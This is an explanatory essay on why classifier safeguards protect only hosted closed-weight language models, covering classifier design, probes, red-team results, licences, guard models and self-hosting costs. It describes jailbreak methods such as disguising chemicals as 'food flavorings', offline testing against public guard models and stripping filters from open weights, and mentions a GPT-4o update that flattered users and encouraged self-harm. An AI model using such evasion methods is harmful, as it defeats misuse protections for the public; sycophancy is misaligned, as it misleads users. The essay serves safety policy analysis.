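# Why classifier safeguards protect only AI models whose weights stay closed and hosted

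## How a classifier safeguard works on a hosted model

A classifier safeguard is a program that screens the text going into and coming out of an AI model and can block either. Companies that sell access to powerful language models run such programs to keep customers from getting help with, for example, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The screening program is separate from the model it protects.

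### Weights, inference and hosting

A language model consists of its weights, which are a very large set of numbers, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights over trillions of words and word fragments until the calculation predicts well which fragment comes next. Further training turns the result into an assistant that answers questions. Everything the model has learned is in the weights, which the developer can store as an ordinary file. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, has about 27 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up some 54 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick.

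Running a model, called inference, requires the weights file, inference software and hardware with enough memory. The software loads the weights, splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the approximation that each token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, or about 8 billion for a model with 4 billion weights.

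The host is whoever controls the computers and software that run the model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and either hosts the model or lets chosen cloud companies host it. For example, customers can use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's own service or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). They send and receive text over the internet but never have access to the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download. Anyone who downloads them and has the hardware can host the model.

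### One request, from login to later review

When a customer asks a Claude model how to purify a restricted chemical, the request arrives with the account's credentials, and the service looks up which safeguards apply to that account. Anthropic sells its strongest model under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing security or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. Under the procedure in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), staff vet applicants for exemptions by hand, checking that the organisation is legitimate, follows the company's policies and keeps its own systems secure. The company also pays outside firms to watch for leaked access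 keys, since a key stolen from an exempt organisation could let a thief bypass the classifiers. After checking the account, the service passes on the request with a setting that determines which classifiers will screen it.

The input classifier then receives the whole prompt. In the original design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), it is a language model retrained only to estimate whether a prompt seeks forbidden content. The team started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what to forbid, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training generated example questions and answers for each category. The team then made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that bypass a model's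 safeguards. To change what the classifier blocks, the host can rewrite the list and retrain. Anthropic did this for biology in August 2026, and in its tests the new classifier intervened on biology-related requests about 85% less often (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). If the classifier's score crosses a threshold set by the host, the request stops there. Otherwise the prompt goes to the model.

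The model generates its answer one token at a time, and the service shows the text to the user as it appears. An output classifier therefore cannot wait for the finished answer. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to estimate, after every token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Write $t_{1:T}$ for an answer of $T$ tokens, and let $y$ be 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. Training minimises

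$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big).$$

The sum runs over every prefix of the answer, from the first token alone to the full text. The binary cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is a penalty that grows as the estimate $p$ moves away from the true label. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards next-token prediction and keeps training stable. Because the classifier is trained on every prefix, its score can rise well before the harmful part of an answer is complete, and the service cuts the answer off at the first token whose score crosses the threshold.

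The classifier produces only a number, and the host's software has to act on it. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, a flaw in the serving software let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged an answer, and for a while one attacker appeared to have beaten the system.

Attackers also found ways through the gap between the two classifiers. They asked the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", for instance, so that the answer looked harmless to a program that could not see the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues closed much of this gap with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt. To make it cheap they split the work into two stages. A linear probe, a small formula applied to the intermediate numbers that the model computes anyway, screens everything. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, such a probe needs about 377,000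 operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. When the probe's score $z$ is high enough, the service sends the exchange to a larger classifier and combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

In a month-long trial, about 5.5% of live traffic reached the second stage. A flag from the probe leads only to a closer check, so the designers could let it flag content often. OpenAI uses a similar two-tier system, whose first tier tests only whether the content relates to biology.

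At the last stage, the host can respond to a flag without refusing the request. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Whatever the outcome, the host can keep a record. Anthropic stores all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, including traffic that comes through other companies' clouds, and runs slower checks that would delay a live conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer check that starts as soon as an answer ends. A short instruction is added to the conversation, and the model briefly assesses whether the exchange looks harmful, what kind of harm it involves, and how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, this check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger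 classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations. These figures measure agreement with another automated check, not the share of all misuse caught.

Human reviewers can then examine the account, and engineers can fix the classifier, with small adjustments often taking one to ten days. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

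### How refusal training differs

Claude models also decline many harmful requests without a classifier. Developers use refusal training, which trains the model further on examples of how to respond to harmful requests and changes its weights. The model then produces refusals through the same calculation as any other answer, so the host has no separate program to switch off or threshold to adjust. Because refusal training is a weight-level safeguard, a copy of the model file includes it, though it may not last if someone tries to remove it.

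A classifier doesn't change the protected model's weights. It has its own weights and threshold, and it runs only when the host's software sends it text. Two of Anthropic's newer checks use the protected model itself, but they also depend on the host. The linear probe works on numbers from inside the model, but its formula is a separate set of numbers that the host must store and apply. Self-assessment uses the model as the judge, but only if the host appends the instruction.

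Sharma and colleagues compared refusal training with classifiers on a sample of prompts from their attack tests. A model with no refusal training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of the prompts, and refusal training reduced this only to about 14%. An input classifier reduced it to 2%, and input and output classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. The comparison puts refusal training at a disadvantage, because the prompts came from people trying to get past a model that already had it. Refusal training presumably does much better against plain harmful requests, but it does little against people who set out to defeat it, and classifiers are meant to stop those people.

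### What the classifiers achieve, and at what cost

In the main automated test, Sharma and colleagues tried 5,681 jailbreak attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all aimed at chemical-weapons questions and using techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. The success rate was 86% with refusal training alone and fell to 4.4% with the classifiers running, the latter figure according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points across 5,000 ordinary conversations.

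The team also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. The ten target questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody had obtained answers to all ten with even half the detail a model without safeguards would give. However, that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial service. A different version did less well in a public challenge, where 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and four of them went on to do so on all eight, each after at least 33 estimated hours. Misuse was still possible, but the classifiers raised the effort required from a quick trick to something like a week of skilled work.

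Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs in later attack tests. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a single attack drew answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Screening compute (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
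| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The drop in added computation is the firmest result. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, which removes most of the commercial reason for leaving classifiers out. The gain in robustness is less certain. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is too few to establish a rate, since a standard 95% interval extends to about 0.028 per thousand attempts, above the previous generation's rate of 0.019. The tests also used different Claude models. Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the first figure comes from the chemical-weapons classifiers of 2025. Compared with the previous-generation system in the table, refusals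 fell by about a third.

A jailbreak that gets past the classifier may still make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of graduate-level science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. When they disguised the questions with each of two jailbreaks, its score fell to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The gap between those two scores worried them, since it suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that lowers the score less.

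Later results have been similar. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. For the next version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, and fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

All of these results come from traffic that a host chose to send through its classifiers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic left its bioweapon classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, so the classifiers gave no protection in those exchanges. A developer that hosts its own model can switch the classifiers back on, but it loses that control when someone else runs the weights.

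## Why the filter depends on whoever runs the model

A developer that gives up control of a model's weights also gives up control of the classifier that screens it. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The classifier is a program separate from the model.
2. Running the classifier leaves the model's weights unchanged, and so leaves its capability unchanged.
3. Whoever hosts the model decides which programs run.

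Therefore the classifier constrains the users of a host that runs it, and never the host itself.

Suppose one person uses a model through the company that hosts it, and another runs a copy of the weights on his own machine. The customer's questions and the model's answers pass through the company's classifier filter. The man with the weights gets the same model without the filter, because his inference software needs only the weights to produce answers. The customer has access to the model's guarded capability, which is what a malicious user can get from it with its safeguards running. Unguarded capability is what such a user can get with no safeguards at all. The man with the weights gets closer to unguarded capability by not running the filter, and only weight-level safeguards, such as refusal training, still limit what he can get.

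Each premise rules out one way the filter might still have stopped him. If the model needed the classifier to work, he would have to run both. If the classifier had weakened the model itself, his copy would be weaker too. And if someone else decided what his computer runs, that person could make him use the filter.

### Probes and the model's own calculations

Some classifiers look more like part of the model than a separate program. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built a filter for requests that seek help with cyberattacks. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through Gemini 2.5 Flash and saved the intermediate numbers, called activations, from one layer in the middle of the network. They then trained a probe on these numbers to tell the two groups of prompts apart. In its simplest form, the probe multiplies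 the activations $x_j$ of each of the $n$ tokens by a list of learned numbers $w$ and takes the average:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{T}x_j.$$

The software converts $f$ into a score between 0 and 1, which the host compares with a threshold, as with any other classifier.

Training the probe did not change Gemini's weights. Gemini computes the activations for every prompt, whether or not a probe uses them, so software that skips the probe gets the same answer from the model. The same is true of the probes that Cunningham and colleagues combined with separate classifiers to protect Claude.

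Probes depend on the host more than ordinary text classifiers do. A hospital that buys access to a chatbot could put its own text filter between the chatbot and its staff, but it could not run a probe, because probes read the model's activations, which stay on the host's machines.

Probes make filtering cheaper. When Kramár and colleagues used a language model only for prompts on which the probe was uncertain, the combination performed better than the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The lower cost makes it easier for hosts that want a filter to run one, but it gives other hosts no reason to do so.

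A developer could go further and build the probe into the network, so that a high score changes the answer. The filter would then be part of the weights instead of a separate program, and anyone who had the weights could try to edit it out.

### Training a classifier's judgments into the model

Developers can also retrain the model on what a classifier catches, which does change the weights. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with an output classifier. When the classifier catches a jailbreak, the developer adds it to the training data for both the classifiers and the assistant, and updates all of them every 24 hours.

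The retraining changes the model here, and the developer could have done it with examples from any other source. Switching the classifier on or off for a request still doesn't change the weights. The behavior the model learns from the examples is a weight-level safeguard, like refusal training.

Clymer and colleagues divide safeguards into those that shape a model's capabilities and those that gate them. A developer shapes capabilities by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or by trying to remove knowledge after training. A developer gates them by leaving the knowledge in the model and trying to keep users from reaching it. Refusal training and classifiers both gate capabilities, but refusal training does so by changing the weights, while a classifier is separate from them. A classifier can therefore sharply reduce what customers get from a model without changing what the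 weights contain.

### What a licence can do

A developer that publishes weights can attach licence conditions, and many licences forbid harmful uses. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), private companies that use open-weight models will probably comply, because breaking the terms exposes them to legal risk. An anonymous person who wants help with a weapon has much less reason to worry about breaching a licence.

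It is also unclear whom the terms bind. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) points out that terms of service can bind, at most, the people who deal with the company. Someone who gets the weights from a third party may never have agreed to them. Licences that restrict use rely on copyright instead, but it is uncertain whether copyright covers model weights. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* also reports the argument that a developer cannot sue people who received the model indirectly, and that direct recipients have no duty to enforce the terms against them.

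License terms often disappear when developers build a model into an application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) audited 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of cases where a model went into an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive clauses by relicensing under permissive terms. Much of this is presumably carelessness, but the application's users may never see the original terms.

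Some developers impose no such conditions. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no restrictions on use, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025). Courts had not yet tested the restrictions in other licences. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them that way anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that legal protections offer little practical security once weights are public.

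Better law could fix some of these problems, for instance by settling the copyright question. But a licence works through the threat of a penalty, and the developer has to find out about a breach before it can act. Even an enforceable clause requiring everyone to run a filter would leave the host to decide whether to obey. Only something like hardware that could not run a model without its filter would remove that choice.

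### Leaving a filter out and defeating it

An attacker on a hosted service has to defeat the classifier, which took skilled people dozens of hours in tests of Anthropic's system. A person who hosts the model can leave the classifier out, and the model then answers plain questions at full quality without a jailbreak.

The difference is easy to see if one writes down what a classifier achieves overall. Let $q$ be the share of harmful requests that pass through the classifier, and let $r$ be the share of those that it stops. The share of all harmful requests that it stops is then

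$$q \times r.$$

Research on robustness raises $r$. On a developer's own service, $q$ is close to 1, so the product $qr$ rises by almost as much. For someone who runs the weights without the filter, $q$ is 0, so the product is 0 even for a perfect classifier. The improvements from one generation of Anthropic's classifiers to the next may be large for its customers, but they do nothing to stop this person. A weak classifier that every request must pass through can prevent more harm than a strong one that malicious users leave out.

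Casper and colleagues think that filters can be very valuable to release alongside open weights, but that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable them. They therefore leave output filters off their list of 16 open technical problems in open-weight safety, which covers only safeguards that a user cannot trivially disable. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) sorts safeguards by how much control the developer needs over the environment where the model runs, and concludes that input and output controls cannot constrain malicious users who have direct access to the weights.

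Bengio and colleagues make a milder claim, that safeguards are "more easily removed" from open-weight models. They name three ways to remove them: retraining the model for harmful purposes, undoing its safety training, and removing the parts of the code meant to prevent harmful use. These methods differ in the effort they require. Developers can try to make the first two harder by making the weights harder to modify, but that would not stop someone from removing a filter, which requires no change to the weights.

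However, Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. A filter that comes with the software may well stop these people from producing harmful material by accident or on a whim. The three-premise argument is about what a host is able to do, so it implies little about casual users, and a developer that publishes weights has good reason to include a filter for them. But companies build classifiers against chemical and biological weapons mainly to stop determined people, and a default filter won't stop them.

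### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

Stable Diffusion, which turns written descriptions into images, is an early example of a model whose weights were released together with a filter. Stability AI made it available for anyone to download in August 2022. According to the company's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the software package included by default a safety classifier that removed images the user might not want, and people could readily adjust its settings. A filter like this can work well under the user's control, since the user wants it to work. That control is a problem when the filter is supposed to protect other people from the user.

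In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, the Hugging Face user natolambert proposed a description of the checker for the model's documentation. The model was intended to be used with the checker, which compared each finished image with a fixed set of unsuitable concepts and had a hand-set value for each. The developers hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. Hiding them makes it harder to steer an image past the filter, but does not stop someone from running the model without it.

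The checker was also a separate component. On the download page for one version, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, it has its own folder, which contains a 1.22-gigabyte weights file. It examined images only after the model had made them, so when it ran on someone's home computer, the complete image already existed there.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This doesn't show how much harm came from leaving out the checker, because people also retrained these models to produce such material. The checker could not have prevented the harm, because the people making the material controlled the software.

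Stability AI now uses different safeguards for hosted and released models. According to its *Stable Safety*, the company screens prompts and outputs in its own applications and API, and may suspend accounts that break its rules. For the versions of Stable Diffusion that it develops alone, it removes unsafe images from the training data, a protection that stays in the weights after release.

### Logs, bans, patches and withdrawal

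On a hosted service, a classifier does more than block individual requests. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper logs every request that its classifiers reject. If a user keeps making suspicious requests, the developer temporarily suspends the account, then issues a warning, and finally bans the user. In the worst cases, a person reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard for banned users to return under another name. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market when they are cheap enough for a novice to afford. It uses all of these jailbreaks in its daily retraining.

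Attackers on such a service therefore risk losing their account when an attempt fails and revealing their technique when it succeeds. Someone who runs the model at home can try a thousand phrasings without anybody noticing, which also makes refusal training weaker, even though it is still in the weights. Bengio and colleagues add that malicious actors may use open-weight models to look for vulnerabilities in similar closed ones, since the providers of closed models would be watching for such attempts.

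*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that a hosting developer can shut the system down as a last resort. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can copy, modify and pass them on without the developer knowing.

A host can also fix mistakes for everyone at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released a few months later and that had more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could publish a better version, but it could not replace the copies people already had. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misuse, but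 determined users can still get a copy from anyone who kept one.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released with the models, warns that determined attackers could retrain them to bypass refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. It also says that businesses may need to add their own safeguards to match those on OpenAI's service. OpenAI called the document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems in which the models run.

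### Which parts of a safety case need the developer to be the host

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for an AI assistant that, without safeguards, could seriously help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They aim to show that safeguards keep the risk the assistant adds below an acceptable level.

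They estimate risk from the time it takes to succeed. Let $a$ be the expected number of attempts, $D$ the expected damage from each success, $f_T(t)$ the distribution of how long people keep trying, and $p(t)$ the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$. The risk is then

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt,$$

and the assistant's uplift is the risk with the assistant minus the risk without it. Safeguards affect the result only by slowing people down. If a novice with an unguarded assistant makes $Q$ requests per day, then $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days. Evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further $E(r)$ days, so that

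$$p_{\text{guarded}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{unguarded}}(r/Q).$$

Suppose a novice needs 300 answers and asks 10 questions a day. Without safeguards, he has them after 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, he needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success, and many people in his position will have given up by then.

Someone who runs the weights themselves spends no time evading classifiers or replacing banned accounts. They may have to spend time undoing the refusal training, but only once. After that, $E(r)$ stops growing, however many questions they ask. On a hosted service it can keep growing, because the developer bans accounts and fixes the jailbreaks it finds.

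The table shows which of the main claims in the safety case hold only if the developer hosts the model.

| Claim in Clymer and colleagues' safety case | Does the developer have to be the host? |
|---|---|
| The assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one known pathway | No, but for released weights the tests would have to cover modified versions of the model |
| The test requests represent what a malicious user would ask | No |
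| The testers are more skilled and better motivated than real novices | No |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Only in part: a user who has the weights can change its behaviour |
| The safeguards in the tests are no stronger than those in use | Yes: other hosts choose their own safeguards |
| The estimate of how much time account bans cost attackers is cautious | Yes: a person who runs the weights has no account to lose |
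| The developer can correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Yes |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Yes |

The last claim in the table depends most directly on hosting. Clymer and colleagues support it partly by judging that nobody outside the developer is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. That is reasonable for a hosted model if the weights are secure. Once the weights are public, anyone who can run the model can leave out the classifiers, and the people the safety case is about have a motive to do so.

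The claim that the developer can correct problems within a month fails for a similar reason once the weights are released. Clymer and colleagues simulated what happens if someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards of a hosted model. With their example settings, the risk took about three months to cross the acceptable level, because misuse attempts take time. A developer that reacts within a month can therefore restrict access before the risk gets that high. If the developer releases the weights, people can run the model without the classifiers, so the risk starts building on the day of release and the developer can no longer restrict access.

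Clymer and colleagues consider only hosted models. They leave out other arguments, such as the claim that open-weight models make up for their dangers by helping society defend itself. In their analysis, better defences would reduce the damage from a successful attempt or the chance that an attempt succeeds. A developer that wants to justify releasing a dangerous model's weights would have to make this kind of argument, because it could no longer rely on classifiers to slow attackers down.

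## Closed and hosted are two separate conditions

Whether a model is closed depends on who has a copy of its weights, and whether a filter runs depends on whose software handles each request. The best-known AI companies both keep the weights and run the model, but one can happen without the other. A developer can install closed weights on a customer's own servers, where there may be no filter, and a cloud company can put a strict filter in front of an open-weight model.

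### Five hosting arrangements

A developer has the most control when it keeps the weights and runs the model itself. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards (Cody 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*). Anthropic could switch the models off for everyone and bring them back on new terms because its customers never had a copy of the weights.

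When a cloud company such as Amazon sells access to Claude, Anthropic's filter depends partly on that company honoring its contract. Anthropic keeps records of traffic through these clouds, so it evidently retained a good deal of control in the contracts. A cloud company that dropped the filter would risk losing a valuable supplier.

Closed weights can also run on the customer's own machines. Google sells Gemini models as part of Google Distributed Cloud, a package of hardware and software that customers can run on their premises, even without an outside network connection. Governments and banks want this for data that must not leave the building. Google can include a filter, but on a disconnected machine it can't read the logs or suspend an account, and a fix for a new jailbreak has to wait until someone brings the update in. Only technical locks and the contract keep the customer's administrators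 from turning the filter off. The risk is still smaller than with published weights, but mainly because Google chooses its customers, not because of the classifier.

An open-weight model can also be hosted behind a filter. When Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to its Azure cloud in January 2025, it turned on its own content filter by default and let customers opt out. For customers who leave it on, the filter works as it would on a closed model. But DeepSeek had already published R1's weights, so someone whose request Azure refused could send the same request to another host.

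| Arrangement | Example | Who chooses the code | Whom a filter protects, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights, developer hosts | Claude Fable 5 on Anthropic's own service | Anthropic | The public, from Anthropic's customers |
| Closed weights, cloud partner hosts | Claude Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft | The cloud company and Anthropic, under contract | The public, from the cloud company's customers |
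| Closed weights on the customer's machines | Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Google supplies it and the customer's administrators operate it | The customer, from misuse by its own staff; the public, from the customer only if the locks hold |
| Open weights, a third party hosts and filters | DeepSeek R1 on Microsoft Azure | Microsoft, or a customer who opts out of the filter | Users, from harmful answers; the public, only from people who don't switch to another host |
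| Open weights, the user hosts | Kimi K3 on the user's own or rented hardware | The user | The user, from unwanted answers; nobody, from the user |

The possibility of switching hosts matters a great deal. Suppose host $i$ receives a share $s_i$ of all the harmful requests that people make to a model, and stops a share $r_i$ of those. The share stopped overall is

$$\sum_i s_i r_i.$$

If ten hosts offer a model, and nine of them stop 95% of harmful requests while the tenth stops none, together they stop 85.5% when the requests are spread evenly. But people who want harmful answers will look for the host that gives them, and if they all move to the tenth host, none of their requests are stopped. A developer with closed weights chooses the hosts and can require all of them to filter, whereas nobody controls who hosts a model with open weights.

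### Guard models

Several developers publish open-weight filters, called guard models, so that anyone who hosts a language model can screen its traffic. Meta built the first Llama Guard, released in December 2023, by further training a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on about 14,000 labelled prompts and answers. It reads a conversation and writes "safe" or "unsafe". For unsafe conversations, it adds a category of harm such as criminal planning. Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, also screens images. In the documentation for its language models, Meta tells developers not to deploy them in isolation and recommends Llama Guard as one of the protections to add.

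Alibaba's Qwen team released the Qwen3Guard classifiers in September 2025, in three sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion weights. One version classifies finished texts, and another scores each token while the protected model is still generating text, much as Anthropic's output classifier does. Qwen3Guard also has a "controversial" label between "safe" and "unsafe", and each host decides whether to block texts with that label.

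OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025, checks text against a policy the host writes in ordinary language, rather than a fixed list of harms, and gives reasons for its decision. OpenAI's examples were a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find fake reviews. The company warned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples could still do better, and that running a reasoning model on everything a large platform publishes would be slow and expensive.

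All three are tools for hosts that have their own reasons to screen. A company that builds a homework helper on an open-weight model wants to keep children from seeing sexual material and to avoid bad press. Its guard model also protects outsiders to some extent, for instance when a customer asks the homework helper to write threats to a classmate. The host wants the filter to work in both cases. If the host is the one writing the threats, he won't install a guard model, and nobody else can add one to his copy of the model.

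The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) takes much the same view. It comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM series of open-weight models. The framework recommends publishing guard models even though anyone with the weights can disable them, partly because the guard models give other developers a starting point for their own safety systems.

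Public guard models have a weakness that private classifiers lack. An attacker can download the guard model a host uses and test phrasings offline until one passes, without risking an account. A host can make this harder by retraining the guard model or, with gpt-oss-safeguard, by keeping its written policy secret. A small company that installs a guard model unchanged gets protection against ordinary users, but probably much less against an attacker who tests phrasings first.

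### What it costs to run a large open model

It may seem unrealistic for one person to run a private copy of an open-weight model, because the largest models don't fit on ordinary computers. If private hosting is too expensive for almost everyone, most use of open-weight models passes through companies that could filter it, and the gap in protection between open and closed models is smaller than it looks.

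Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made a similar argument in April 2026 in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and many people were warning about the day an open-weight model matched it. Lambert replied that besides the weights, an attacker would need a harness (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks) and the computing power and software to run the model. He guessed, stressing that his figures were rough, that a model like Mythos might have 8 trillion weights and need about 100 Nvidia H100 chips, at around $10,000 a day, and might still be slow. He concluded that far fewer people could run such a model than download it, so the best attackers would get better tools but not every teenager would.

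The release of Kimi K3 three months later gives a better idea of the costs. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights on 27 July, and vLLM, a free program for running language models, supported the model the same day. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and is a mixture-of-experts model. It consists largely of 896 blocks called experts, of which only 16 work on any one token. This reduces the arithmetic, since only about 104 billion weights are active at a time. But the next token may need different experts, so the machine has to keep all the weights in fast memory, where they take up about 1.4 to 1.56 terabytes.

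Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips. *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, estimates that 64 of Nvidia's B200s would cost 25.6 million yuan (about $3.6 million), at about 400,000 yuan each, and compares the total to the price of two Rolls-Royce Phantoms. *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (2026), by the columnist 快刀青衣, gives a lower figure of about 17 million yuan and adds that 64 chips at full load draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary home's supply.

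These sums overstate what a single person would need. Moonshot's recommendation is for serving many users quickly, but one person needs only enough memory to hold one copy of the model. The cloud company Lambda runs one copy on 16 chips in its deployment guide. vLLM's instructions for running the model, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommend two servers with H200 chips and rate the job "hard". The table compares this with other open-weight models, using the Chinese server prices that 凤凰网 reported.

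| Model | Weights | Hardware | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 8 H200s | 1.88 million yuan ($270,000) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 16 H200s | 3.76 million yuan ($530,000) |
| Kimi K3, one copy for few users | 2.8 trillion | 16 H200s | 3.76 million yuan ($530,000) |
| Kimi K3, as Moonshot recommends | 2.8 trillion | 64 B200s | 25.6 million yuan ($3.6 million), chips only |

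Hardly anyone would have to buy the hardware. In *Kimi K3*, the rental company Vast.ai offers chips by the hour with templates that start the model, and says that one server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300s is enough. Lambert's figures imply a price of about $4.20 per chip per hour, or about $1,600 a day for 16 chips. Newer chips cost more, so a careful estimate might double this. The $30,000 budget of the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case would pay for 9 to 18 days of private access to Kimi K3.

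Private use still costs far more than hosted use. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output, according to 快刀青衣. Someone who needed 300 answers of 2,000 tokens each would pay Moonshot about $9, but would pay thousands of dollars to rent chips for a few days. Ordinary users therefore have good reason to go through a host. But private hosting is also a large legitimate business. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI reportedly reached $1 billion in yearly revenue largely by installing models on customers' own premises. Someone who wants to avoid a host's filter can pay for private hosting, and the price is modest next to the cost of a serious attack.

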